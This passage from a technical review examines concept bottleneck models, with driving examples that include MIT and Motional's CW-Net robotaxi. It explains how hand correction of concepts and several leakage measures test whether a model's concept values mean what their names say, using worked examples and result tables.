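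Good control predictions show that the scores contain information useful for driving, but not that a phrase with a high score describes the scene. Each score depends on the whole image, so a long list of scores can preserve much of what the image contains, regardless of which phrases are used. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with digits, where the probabilities of two irrelevant concepts helped to distinguish odd digits from even ones.

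A simple control would be to replace the phrases with unrelated ones, such as descriptions of kitchens, and train the model again. If it steered just as well, the meaning of the phrases would have contributed nothing to its accuracy. A clear drop in accuracy would still not show that each phrase matches the right scenes. People would have to check that by judging which phrases are true of each frame in a sample.

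### A concept layer in a robotaxi

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and the autonomous-vehicle company Motional tested the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) on the road in a Motional robotaxi. They described the network in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

The car already had a planner, a neural network that turns camera and lidar data into a summary of the surroundings and then into a trajectory. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net sits in the middle of this network. It translates the planner's internal state into concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle" and shows them to the people in the car in real time.

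The team trained it on 130 million scenes, each with several concept labels. Labelling them by hand at one second per scene would take more than four years without a break, so software presumably produced most or all of the labels, perhaps from the recorded positions of nearby objects. Such labels are consistent, like those in SDD-OIA, but they depend on a fixed definition of "close" and on whether the recording system detected a cyclist.

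CW-Net's concepts affect the car's decisions. *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, from the newsletter The Rundown, explains that in the main version, the concept outputs feed into the final stage, which scores the possible trajectories. CW-Net resembles a CBM in this respect and differs from Xu and colleagues' model, whose explanations do not affect the action. Kenny therefore calls CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful".

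A concept can help cause a decision without fully explaining it. A trajectory consists of exact positions and speeds, which "close to cyclist" does not specify. Yet the team trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions, and MIT News reports no loss of driving performance. The final stage must therefore get the missing detail either through other connections or through leakage, where concept values carry more information than their names suggest.

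Imitation also limits how far the explanations apply to the original planner. They describe how the version with the concept layer chooses a trajectory, so they apply to the original only to the extent that it chooses the same trajectories for the same reasons. The two versions could choose the same trajectory for different reasons.

### The cyclist on the test track

On a private track, the robotaxi stopped every time it approached a cyclist, but only because a separate emergency-braking procedure intervened when the car got too close. The planner was not properly configured to detect cyclists and had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision. The safety driver, who sits in the car to take over if necessary, assumed that the car had detected the cyclist, but CW-Net's explanations indicated that it had not.

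In this real case, the car's action was correct but gave a false impression of the reason behind it. The planner did not stop the car, so this is not a reasoning shortcut. But as with the model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights, someone who watched only the car's behaviour would conclude that everything works. If they knew about the fault, the driver could slow down or take over earlier, and engineers could correct it.

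The case also shows that a concept can be judged as a description of the road or of the planner. A "close to cyclist" value that stays low next to a cyclist is wrong about the road, but it describes the planner correctly if the planner has not registered the cyclist. BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA test only whether concepts describe the road. An engineer looking for faults in a planner needs concepts that describe the planner, even where the planner is wrong.

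A low value alone would not have shown that the planner had missed the cyclist, because CW-Net might have failed to identify a cyclist that the planner had detected. The planned trajectory was separate evidence, since it led towards the cyclist.

### What better predictions say about the concepts

In the track tests, the explanations seemed to help the safety driver predict the car's behaviour in surprising situations. The team then ran larger online studies in which non-experts saw simulations of real situations from Las Vegas streets. MIT News reports that participants predicted the vehicle's behaviour significantly better with CW-Net's explanations.

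These results are evidence that the explanations are useful to people, which few studies of concept-based models have tested in a real car. They are weaker evidence that the concepts match their names, because an explanation can improve people's predictions just by appearing before a certain manoeuvre. One example is the extractor whose "red light" concept is true for both pedestrians and red lights. If a dashboard displayed this concept, a passenger would soon learn that the car stops whenever "red light" appears and would predict every stop correctly, even though the name would be false whenever there was only a pedestrian.

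The wrong name causes mistakes when people have to predict what the car will do without seeing the display. If the passenger has concluded that the car responds only to red lights, they would expect it to drive on when there is a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights, but it would stop. Questions about new situations, asked before any explanation appears, therefore test people's understanding of the car better than questions they can answer from the dashboard.

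A comparison group could separate the effect of the names from that of the signals. One group would see "close to cyclist", and the other would see the same signal at the same moments under a neutral name such as "signal A". If both groups predicted equally well, the improvement would come from the timing. If the first group did better in new situations, the names would be adding accurate information about how the car behaves.

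Even then, people might do well with concepts that are right in common situations and wrong in rare ones. A set of scenes with independently checked concepts can directly test whether "close to cyclist" matches actual cyclists. CW-Net had concept labels, which make good concepts more likely, as they did for DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA. CW-Net's success is therefore little evidence of what a planner's concepts would mean if it were trained only on correct trajectories.

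## Correcting concepts by hand as a test

Another way to test a concept is to change its value and see how the predicted action changes. If a driving model bases its decision on "pedestrian" and "red light", correcting a wrong value should improve the decision. But in the first section's example, an operator who correctly set "red light" to false made the car drive towards a pedestrian. A correction can therefore be as informative when it makes the action worse as when it improves it.

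### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Choose which concepts to correct in each image, and how many.
2. Overwrite their predicted values with the true ones and leave the others unchanged.
3. Recompute the label from the new values.
4. Plot label accuracy over the test images against the number of corrected concepts.

Let c be the extracted values for an image x, S the chosen concepts, c_S the values after correction, β the inference layer and y the correct label. If P stands for a share of the test images, the effect of the corrections is:

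change in accuracy = P(β(c_S) = y) − P(β(c) = y)

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, use this formula and a second one, which they call gain. It compares the corrected model with a plain network f₀ that has no concepts:

gain = P(β(c_S) = y) − P(f₀(x) = y)

The change in accuracy can be positive while the gain is negative. In that case, the corrections help, but the plain network, which receives no corrections, is still more accurate.

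The shape of the curve depends heavily on the order of correction. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared six orders on photographs of birds with 112 concepts. Halving the error took 43 corrections per image in random order, but only 12 when starting with the values closest to 0.5, where the extractor is least certain. Correcting the largest concept errors first also worked very well, but this requires knowing the true values in advance, so a tester can do it but an ordinary user can't.

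At the end of the curve, where every concept was corrected, the error fell to zero on the birds but stayed at about 29% on a set of skin photographs. The zero is less impressive than it looks because, before training, Shin and colleagues gave all images of a species the same concept values, decided by majority vote, so a full set of "true" values almost identifies the species. A truthful correction can therefore mislead the model. Most black terns in the data have black underparts, but a few have white ones, and the model may identify those few correctly only if someone sets their underparts to black.

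Careless correction can do even more damage. A common practice is to set a concept to false when the relevant part of the bird is not visible. When Shin and colleagues did this on images for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, the error rose more than sevenfold, although corrections should have changed nothing.

### A pedestrian reported as a red light

In the first section's example, the extractor outputs "red light only" for pedestrians as well as red lights. The table shows the action under the stop rule after each possible correction.

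| True scene | No correction | "Red light" corrected | "Pedestrian" corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| Pedestrian only | stop | go (wrong) | stop | stop |
| Both | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The operator caused the wrong action in the third row. Correcting "pedestrian" to true as well restores the stop. If the four scenes are equally common and the tester starts with "red light", accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, then returns to 100%. If the tester starts with "pedestrian", accuracy stays at 100% and the tester doesn't notice the shortcut.

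The dip lasts longer when more concepts share a label. The full driving rules have six reasons to stop. Suppose a model reports all of them as "red light", and a scene contains only a pedestrian. The predicted action is wrong whenever the tester has corrected "red light" but not yet "pedestrian". If the tester corrects the six concepts in random order, the probability of this after k corrections is k(6 − k)/30. Accuracy on such scenes falls from 100% to 83%, 73% and 70% over the first three corrections, then returns to 100% by the sixth.

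Partial corrections do not expose every shortcut. For the two-concept rule, 26 wrong concept assignments fit the labels. If the tester tries both single corrections in every scene, only 15 of these assignments ever produce a wrong action. They are the ones that report a lone pedestrian as a red light or a lone red light as a pedestrian. The other 11 pass the test. For example, an extractor may add a pedestrian to every scene with a red light, but a true reason to stop remains after either correction.

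Correcting the most uncertain values first saves users the most work, but it is a poor way to find shortcuts because it leaves confident values until last, and a model can be entirely confident in a shortcut. Skirzyński and colleagues correct an image only if the model's probabilities imply a chance of more than 20% that the correction will change the label. For a pedestrian scene with 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", that chance is at most 10%, so their procedure would not correct this scene. A tester looking for shortcuts should try random orders or search for the order that does the most harm.

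If the inference layer is fixed to the true rules, correcting every concept doesn't test the extractor. The rules give the right label for true concepts by definition, so even an extractor that outputs random values would reach 100% label accuracy after correction. When the inference layer is learned, full correction tests whether that layer gives the right label for true concepts.

### Robots and Sudoku boards with known rules

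Skirzyński and colleagues built two generators to test corrections under controlled conditions. Like SDD-OIA, both produce images whose true concepts and labelling rule are known.

The first draws fictional robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. There are 7,680 different robots, which vary in nine body parts such as head, knees and feet. Most parts have two forms, but feet come in ten subtypes, five pointy and five flat. In the main experiments, a robot's type depends on a score:

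score = 6 × (number of these that apply: closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae, triangular ears) + 8 if the feet are pointy − 3 if it has knees − 2 if it has elbows − 16.5

The probability that the robot is a Glorp is 1/(1 + e^(−4.2 × score)). A robot with three of the five features, flat feet and no knees or elbows scores 1.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. The same robot with elbows scores −0.5 and has an 89% probability of being a Drent.

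Users can change this rule, the frequency of each robot, the image resolution and the concepts a model receives. They can also hide concept labels or replace the images with written descriptions or tables.

The second generator draws completed Sudoku boards with handwritten digits. A board has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each is true if that group contains all the digits from 1 to 9. The board is valid only if all 27 are true. Users can vary the resolution, the handwriting, the pencil marks in the cells, the board size and the share of wrong training labels.

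### Who makes the correction

On the robots, Skirzyński and colleagues compared three correctors. A perfect corrector always supplies the true value, a simulated expert is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, works from a larger version of the image.

They also compared sets of concepts. The complete-feet set has seven concepts, including "pointy feet". The discovered set contains the concepts that annotators might list if they had seen only some of the robots. It replaces "pointy feet" with one concept for each of the six foot subtypes that occur in training, although all ten subtypes occur in the test. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary CBM, averaged over ten runs. "All" means that every concept is corrected, but only for robots that pass the 20% threshold.

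| Concept set | Corrector | None corrected | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete feet | perfect | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Complete feet | expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Complete feet | language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Discovered | perfect | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Discovered | expert | 77.6% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| Discovered | language model | 77.6% | 80.5% | 80.7% | 80.3% |

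With complete feet and a perfect corrector, a single correction brings almost all of the improvement. Further improvement is hardly possible because elbows affect the label but are in neither concept set. If all robots are equally common, a model given everything except the elbows can reach only about 93%.

The expert does better with one correction than with many, probably because an expert who is wrong a fifth of the time also overwrites values that the extractor had right.

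The language model and the expert are both correct about 80% of the time, but the language model is less useful because its errors are concentrated on the knees. The extractor cannot detect knees in the small images, so this concept needs correction most often, and the language model is right about it only half the time. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two correctors' answers only for knees, accuracy after one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5% for the language model and fell from 88.6% to 84.0% for the expert. Accuracy that stays flat as concepts are corrected can therefore be due to the corrector rather than the predictor.

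### A concept that is missing from the list

The plain network reaches about 88% on the robots. With complete feet and all concepts corrected, the CBM gains over 4 percentage points. With the discovered concepts, it remains about 2 points behind the plain network even after full correction.

The difference comes from the 40% of test robots whose foot subtype did not occur in training. The correct value of all six foot concepts is "false" for these robots, so even correct values don't indicate whether the feet are pointy. With every concept corrected, the CBM is right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others.

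Three newer architectures can pass the inference layer more information from the image than just the named values, so in principle they could recover the missing foot shape. None of them outperformed the plain network with the discovered concepts, even when the corrector was perfect.

| Architecture | None corrected | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
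| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 85.8% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based CBM (ECBM) | 74.0% | 72.5% | 74.5% | 84.3% |

Because they knew which concept was missing, Skirzyński and colleagues could trace each failure to its cause:

- The CEM represents each concept by a list of numbers, which can hold more than "true" or "false". A classifier trained on these numbers for robots with unseen feet could tell pointy from flat with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on familiar feet managed only 30% to 90% on the unseen ones. The information is there, but in a form that the inference layer never learned to use.
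- The ProbCBM responds to a correction by replacing what it saw in the image with a fixed vector for "present" or "absent". For a concept that the extractor cannot recognise, such as knees, the two vectors are nearly identical. The correction then deletes image information and adds almost none.
- The ECBM uses one encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and to predict the label. Training it to detect an incomplete set of concepts made that encoding worse for the label. Without the concept part of the training, it was 8 points more accurate.

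Like the curve for the red-light shortcut, the ProbCBM's curve dips after a few true corrections and recovers after all of them. The cause is different, so a dip alone does not prove that concept errors were cancelling out.

### Feeding the model its own answers

A useful control is to "correct" the model with its own concept predictions, rounded to true or false. Each concept keeps the truth value the model predicted, so any change in accuracy must come from the overwriting itself.

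Skirzyński and colleagues ran this control on the robots selected for correction. With complete feet, the ordinary CBM's accuracy did not change when it received its own answers and rose by 25.4 points when it received the true ones. For a CBM whose concepts a language model had written and whose training required no human concept labels, accuracy fell by 7.8 points in both cases, regardless of whether the new values were true. It fell because the inference layer had relied on leakage, which overwriting removed.

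The same kind of model also did badly on real photographs. On 25 species of birds, correcting every concept lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. Correcting the concepts of a CBM trained on human annotations of the same birds raised its accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from a single run.

### Full correction as a test of the learned rule

The Sudoku experiments test full correction with a learned inference layer. The model labels a board only when its confidence passes a threshold chosen to make 99% of its labels correct. It defers the other boards to a person, who can check individual rows, columns or blocks instead of the whole board.

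On clear images, the ordinary CBM labelled 79.8% of the boards without help, 84.0% after up to three checks per deferred board and 88.5% after all the checks that could help. Perception errors do not explain the remaining boards, because 42% of the deferred boards stayed deferred even when Skirzyński and colleagues set all 27 concepts to their true values. The learned inference layer gave boards with two broken constraints an average probability of 0.89 of being valid, although a single broken constraint makes a board invalid.

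With the true rule in its place, correcting every concept would have labelled every board correctly and hidden this fault. Knowing the rule still helps in practice. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, a CBM with the fixed rule lost no accuracy, while one with a learned inference layer lost about five points.

### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies true corrections that make predictions worse. It defines the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the average loss after the correction minus the average loss before. Loss measures how far a prediction is from the right answer, so it can rise even if the predicted label stays the same. The paper calls the harm partial when some concepts remain uncorrected.

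Their models have named concepts plus unnamed values that carry whatever the named ones leave out. A driving version of the example in their proof shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the only named concept is "red light", and one unnamed value is 1 if either the model predicts a red light or there is a pedestrian, but not both. The inference layer can then compute from these two values whether there is a pedestrian.

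Now the road has a pedestrian and no red light, but the model wrongly predicts a red light. With both a pedestrian and a predicted red light, the unnamed value is 0. The inference layer correctly concludes from the predicted red light and the 0 that there is a pedestrian. An operator then correctly sets "red light" to false. The unnamed value stays at 0, so the same calculation now gives no pedestrian. The car drives on because the correction changed only one of two values that have to be interpreted together.

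In the original example, the label is a number, and the harm from correction can be arbitrarily large. If the concept is wrong in 5% of cases and the omitted factor counts three times as much as the named one, correction raises the average squared error from 0.05 to 0.45. It makes the existing errors larger but adds no new ones, so the share of wrong labels stays at 5% and an accuracy curve would not show the harm.

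Verghese and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to missing concepts. The less the named concepts determine the label, the more the inference layer depends on combinations of named and unnamed values. Correcting a named concept can then create a combination that never occurred in training. This problem can arise even when no concepts are missing. If someone corrects "red light" to true but leaves "green light" as true, the inference layer receives a combination that real traffic lights rarely produce.

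To test this on the bird photographs, they drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 available and trained models on each set. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Correction did more harm when the set explained less about the species. They also trained some models to predict well once every concept is corrected. For these models, correcting every concept no longer did harm, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one harmful state.

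That percentage counts any rise in average loss above 0.00000001, so a high value does not mean the harm was large. The largest partial harm in these models averaged 0.0054, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct species by about half a percent of its value. Verghese and colleagues measured accuracy only before any correction and after all of them, so their results do not show how often a partial correction changed the predicted species.

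They also propose a remedy, a training penalty that applies whenever one more true correction increases the loss. Combined with the training goal for full correction, it reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average largest harm to 0.0004. By design, the penalty does not adjust the named concepts, so a model can learn to respond better to corrections without predicting those concepts more accurately. Concept error was 0.146 with both additions, slightly above the 0.141 of models trained without either.

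### Separating a used concept from a correct one

If setting a concept to its true value raises accuracy, the inference layer uses that concept, but the extractor may still fail to recognise it. On the robots, correcting the knees improved accuracy most because the extractor could not detect them. If the extractor always gets a concept right, there is nothing to correct, so accuracy does not improve.

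A lack of improvement is just as ambiguous. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a CBM whose inference layer had to give knees a weight of zero. Correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the restriction. The extractor was no better at detecting knees, but its errors on them no longer affected the label.

The model also "uses" a concept only in a limited sense. Koh and colleagues note that a correction changes a value inside the model, not the thing the value stands for. If swelling often accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the value for "swelling" can still improve the diagnosis.

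To judge the extractor and the inference layer separately, a tester has to compare the predicted concepts with the true ones and consider that comparison together with the results of partial and full correction. The comparison requires no extra annotation, because whoever corrects the concepts already knows their true values. The table assumes hard concept values, no unnamed values and a perfect corrector.

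| Predicted concepts | Partial correction | Full correction | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| match the true ones | changes nothing | label right | the concepts and the rule are correct on these scenes |
| match the true ones | changes nothing | label often wrong | the learned rule is wrong, or a concept is missing |
| often wrong | raises accuracy | label right | the extractor misses concepts that the rule uses |
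| often wrong | lowers accuracy in some orders | label right | the concept errors cancelled out, as in a reasoning shortcut |
| often wrong | changes nothing | label right | the errors do not affect the label in these scenes |

If a model passes on soft or unnamed values, a fall in accuracy after a correction has more possible causes. The tester can check whether overwriting alone causes the fall by feeding the model its own rounded answers. This check would not detect the fault in the example with the unnamed value, where the model's own answer changes nothing and only the true answer lowers accuracy. In that case, the tester would also have to remove the unnamed value or recompute it to match the corrected concept.

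The test scenes must include the combinations on which a concept could fail. If pedestrians and zebra crossings always occur together in the footage, the stripe detector from the first section makes no errors to correct, so it falls in the first row of the table.

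## Tests for information hidden in the concept values

Researchers usually round concept values before computing concept accuracy, so it does not detect leakage through soft values. Values of 0.71, 0.83 and 0.97 all count as "yes", but an inference layer that receives the unrounded values can use the differences between them. Most leakage tests instead compare the amount of information about the label in the model's concept values with the amount in the true concepts.

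### Why training rewards leakage

In joint training, the extractor and the inference layer minimise λ × concept loss + label loss, where λ is the weight on the concept loss. Suppose that 30% of scenes have a red light, 20% have a pedestrian, the two are independent, and "red light" is the model's only concept. In scenes without a red light, an extractor that encodes only this concept always outputs a value near 0. The inference layer then minimises the label loss in these scenes by giving "stop" a probability of 0.2, which results in an average label loss of 0.50.

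If the extractor instead outputs 0.02 on an empty road and 0.30 when there is a pedestrian, as in the first section's example, the label loss can fall almost to zero. The concept loss rises to only 0.09, so the leak lowers the total loss for any λ below about 5.7. At a larger λ, a leak can still lower the total loss if the extractor uses smaller differences. With values of 0.001 and 0.01, the concept loss is about 0.003, and the leak lowers the total loss up to a λ of almost 180.

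In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and colleagues observed the effect on synthetic data with the same "either one" rule. At λ = 1, a model with soft values had essentially the same concept accuracy as one with hard values, but its values also varied with the other concept and the label. At λ = 0.01, the values of the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept. In their other experiments, leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero, and it sometimes increased again above a λ of about 10.

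They also identified three design choices that increase leakage:

- **Missing concepts:** leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some of the concepts that the label depends on.
- **An inference layer that is too simple:** leakage was higher in 7 of 9 comparisons when a linear layer had to learn a non-linear rule.
- **Values with too much room:** models that passed on logits, the unbounded numbers from which probabilities are calculated, leaked more than models that passed on probabilities.

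### Predicting the label from irrelevant concepts

An early test uses concepts whose true values reveal nothing about the label. Researchers train one classifier on only the predicted values of these concepts and another on the true values, then compare their accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues used this test in 2021 with the concepts "is a four" and "is a five".

For the label "stop", the six left-turn concepts are natural candidates, since they do not appear in its rule. They can still help predict the label, because in real footage obstacles on the left are probably more common in dense traffic, where the car also has to stop more often. The comparison with true values corrects for this correlation, whereas a comparison with guessing would count it as leakage.

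The test cannot check "red light" or "pedestrian" for leakage about "stop", because both are relevant to "stop". A positive result shows only that the information is available, and the model's own inference layer may not use it.

### The LEAK score

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, extend the test to the whole set of k concepts. Their LEAK score takes four steps:

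1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest.
2. Train two linear classifiers to predict the label from the first ℓ concepts, one using the true values and the other the model's values.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's to obtain gap_ℓ.
4. Repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k and combine the gaps:

LEAK = (1 / (k × Z)) × Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

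Z is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers trained on true values. It is the largest possible average gap, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

In the driving example with both concepts, "pedestrian" comes first because it correlates less strongly with "stop" (0.56) than "red light" does (0.74). True pedestrian values alone give an F1 of 0.625, and true values for both concepts give 1, so Z is 0.1875. If the model's "pedestrian" value also reveals red lights, it predicts the label perfectly by itself. The first gap is then 0.375, and LEAK is 1.

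Leakage in the opposite direction has no effect on the score. If "red light" also reveals pedestrians and "pedestrian" is clean, the first gap is 0. The second is also 0, because the two true concepts already determine the label. The score detects leakage only when a concept carries information about concepts later in the order. That order depends on how common the concepts are, so if pedestrians appeared in 30% of scenes and red lights in 20%, the same model would score 1 instead of 0.

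Debole and colleagues point out that a linear classifier can also miss information that a value encodes non-linearly. They found leakage in ordinary CBMs on all three of their datasets, with scores of 0.18 on rendered objects, 0.41 on celebrity faces and 0.10 on birds. The rendered objects showed leakage even though their concept predictions were nearly perfect.

A single score also doesn't show which concepts leak. On the faces, the CBM's score of 0.41 came largely from a few concepts, especially "big lips" and "bald". A model whose concept values came from a pretrained vision-language model scored 0.42, but its leakage was small and spread across all the concepts. Plotting the gap for each ℓ shows this difference.

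### Two measures from information theory

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the label y that remains once the concepts c are known, and mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what the predicted values ĉ reveal about the label beyond the true concepts:

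I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. Each classifier's average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label, estimates one of the two entropies. They rescale the probabilities first because these must be well calibrated.

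They validated the measure on synthetic data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. Some input features determined the true concepts, while the others affected only the label and the "predicted" values. Assigning more features to the true concepts left less information to leak, and the estimate fell as expected in nearly all settings, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 examples and used 50 or 200 concepts. The estimate was most reliable with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. With random forests it was often negative, which means that the classifier with more inputs made worse predictions. The true quantity cannot be negative.

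This validation shows that the estimate moves in the right direction, but not that its size is correct. The "predicted" values also came from a formula rather than a trained extractor. In a preliminary experiment with a jointly trained CBM, the estimate fell as λ rose, in line with the results of Parisini and colleagues.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage for each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much the predicted value and the true value of concept i each reveal about the label:

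CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)))

Averaging over concepts or pairs gives a score for the whole model. In the driving example, the true "red light" value removes 49% of the uncertainty about "stop". A predicted value that fully reveals the label removes 100%, so its CTL is 0.51.

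To validate the scores, the researchers compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. In one pair, trained on rendered shapes, both models predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept values with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy, while the other's accuracy fell to 67 percentage points below that of an inference layer trained on true concepts. CTL and ICL distinguished the models in each pair and, as intended, were close to zero for hard CBMs.

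Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. But Parisini and colleagues consider correction an insensitive test, because a model that responds well to it can still leak. We therefore cannot tell from these correlations whether CTL detects the leakage that correction misses.

### The same faults under four measures

The table shows the measures applied to the driving example, with both concepts in the model and unlimited data. In the first two rows, the leaking value still rounds correctly, but it has a third level when only the other concept is present, such as the 0.30 for a pedestrian without a red light. The last two rows use hard values.

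| What the model's values carry | I(y; ĉ \| c) | LEAK | Average CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red light" also reveals pedestrians | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| "Pedestrian" also reveals red lights | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| The two concepts are swapped | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "Red light" means either, "pedestrian" is always false | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | undefined |

CTL is the only measure that is above zero in every row, but it can miss individual concepts. In the swapped model, the "red light" value contains only information about pedestrians, yet its CTL is 0 because pedestrians reveal less about the label than red lights do. The average CTL is positive only because of the other value.

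I(y; ĉ | c) is zero throughout because the two true concepts determine the label, leaving no uncertainty for the predicted values to reduce, whatever they contain. The true concepts also determine the label of every scene in SDD-OIA. As long as this measure conditions on all the true concepts, it therefore shows no leakage for any model on data labelled by rules.

### The best honest accuracy

Leaving out a concept solves this problem. Because the rule is known, researchers can calculate the highest accuracy that the remaining true concepts allow. For each combination of those concepts, the best guess is its most common label, so the ceiling is:

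ceiling = Σ P(combination) × P(most common label | combination)

With only "red light" in the bottleneck, the model should stop in the 30% of scenes with a red light, which is always right, and go in the other 70%, which is right 80% of the time. If the "red light" value carries no other information, accuracy can be at most 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, because the model fails in the 14% of scenes that have a pedestrian but no red light. A model that reaches 0.97 must get most of those scenes right, so its "red light" value must also carry information about pedestrians.

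Rounding the value then shows where the information is. If accuracy falls to 0.86, the information was in the part of the value that rounding removes. If accuracy stays at 0.97, the rounded value must be wrong in at least 11% of scenes, as would happen if the extractor labelled most pedestrians as red lights.

A model can also leak without exceeding the accuracy ceiling. If its "red light" value raises the probability of "stop" from 0.2 to 0.4 when there is a pedestrian, the predicted action is still "go", but the leak shows up in the log loss. True red lights leave an average uncertainty of 0.51 bits about the label, so a model with a lower log loss on new scenes is leaking even if its accuracy is 0.86. This is the measure of Makonnen and colleagues with one concept left out, and it can now range from 0 to 0.51 bits.

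A tester can leave out "pedestrian" in two ways. Training a new model without that concept shows how training responds to an incomplete list of concepts. Training a classifier on only the "red light" value from an existing model shows whether that value contains hidden information. In the second case, the tester must exclude the model's "pedestrian" value, or its legitimate information would count as leakage.

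Parisini and colleagues obtained similar baselines by training an inference layer on the true values of incomplete concept sets. In one task, the label is true if at least two of three concepts are true. Without the third concept, the baseline was 0.786, close to the 0.79 the rule implies. In another task, the baseline was 0.749, and the calculated value was 0.75. At low λ, models trained on the incomplete sets were far more accurate than these baselines and about as accurate as models with all the concepts. Their accuracy fell at high λ.

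For SDD-OIA, it is better to calculate the ceiling from a very large number of concept combinations, drawn by the generator without rendering any images, than from the test set. With 20 concepts left, most combinations would appear only once in the test set, and the most common label of a single scene is always correct, which would put the ceiling at 1. Drawing many combinations also lets the ceiling account for what the remaining concepts legitimately reveal, for example that a road with a pedestrian on it is not "clear". With 1,464 test scenes and a ceiling of 0.86, chance alone can add about 0.02 to a score, so a score of 0.87 would not be evidence of hidden information. On BDD-OIA, researchers can only estimate the ceiling, because the annotators did not follow the rules.

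### Hard values as a counter-measure

The most direct way to prevent leakage is to round the concept values to zeros and ones before passing them on. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) was another early demonstration of leakage. According to Makonnen and colleagues, it recommended combining rounding with independent training, in which the inference layer learns from true concepts. Rounding limits each value to one bit, and independent training prevents the label from influencing what that bit means. A jointly trained model with rounded values could still use its "red light" bit to mean "pedestrian or red light".

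Published accounts conflict on how well rounding prevents leakage. Sinha and Zhang write that Mahinpei and colleagues found more leakage with hard values than with soft ones, while Makonnen and colleagues report the opposite finding from the same paper. The second account is more plausible, because rounding an extractor's values cannot add information.

Hard values lower accuracy when the concepts do not determine the label. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trained models to predict the shape of a rendered object, with only its colour and size as concepts. An ordinary CBM reached 100% accuracy. Two variants that pass on hard values reached 29.7%, roughly the accuracy that colour and size alone allow in these data, so the ordinary CBM's other 70 points came from leakage.

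### The case for removing leakage

Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage results from how CBMs are trained. The concept loss requires the "red light" value to contain everything needed to recognise a red light but does not penalise extra information, so in principle it could encode the whole image.

Their Minimal CBM penalises information in a concept value beyond the concept itself. For a true-or-false concept, the penalty pulls the value towards +3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false, whatever else is in the image. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value. This masks small differences, such as 0.001 against 0.01, through which an extractor can still leak information when λ is high.

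To measure leakage, they chose properties of the image that are not among the concepts. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about these properties the model's concept values remove, beyond what the true concepts remove. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a Minimal CBM under the strongest penalty.

| Task | Hidden information, CBM | Hidden information, Minimal CBM | Label accuracy, CBM | Label accuracy, Minimal CBM |
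|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Rendered objects (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

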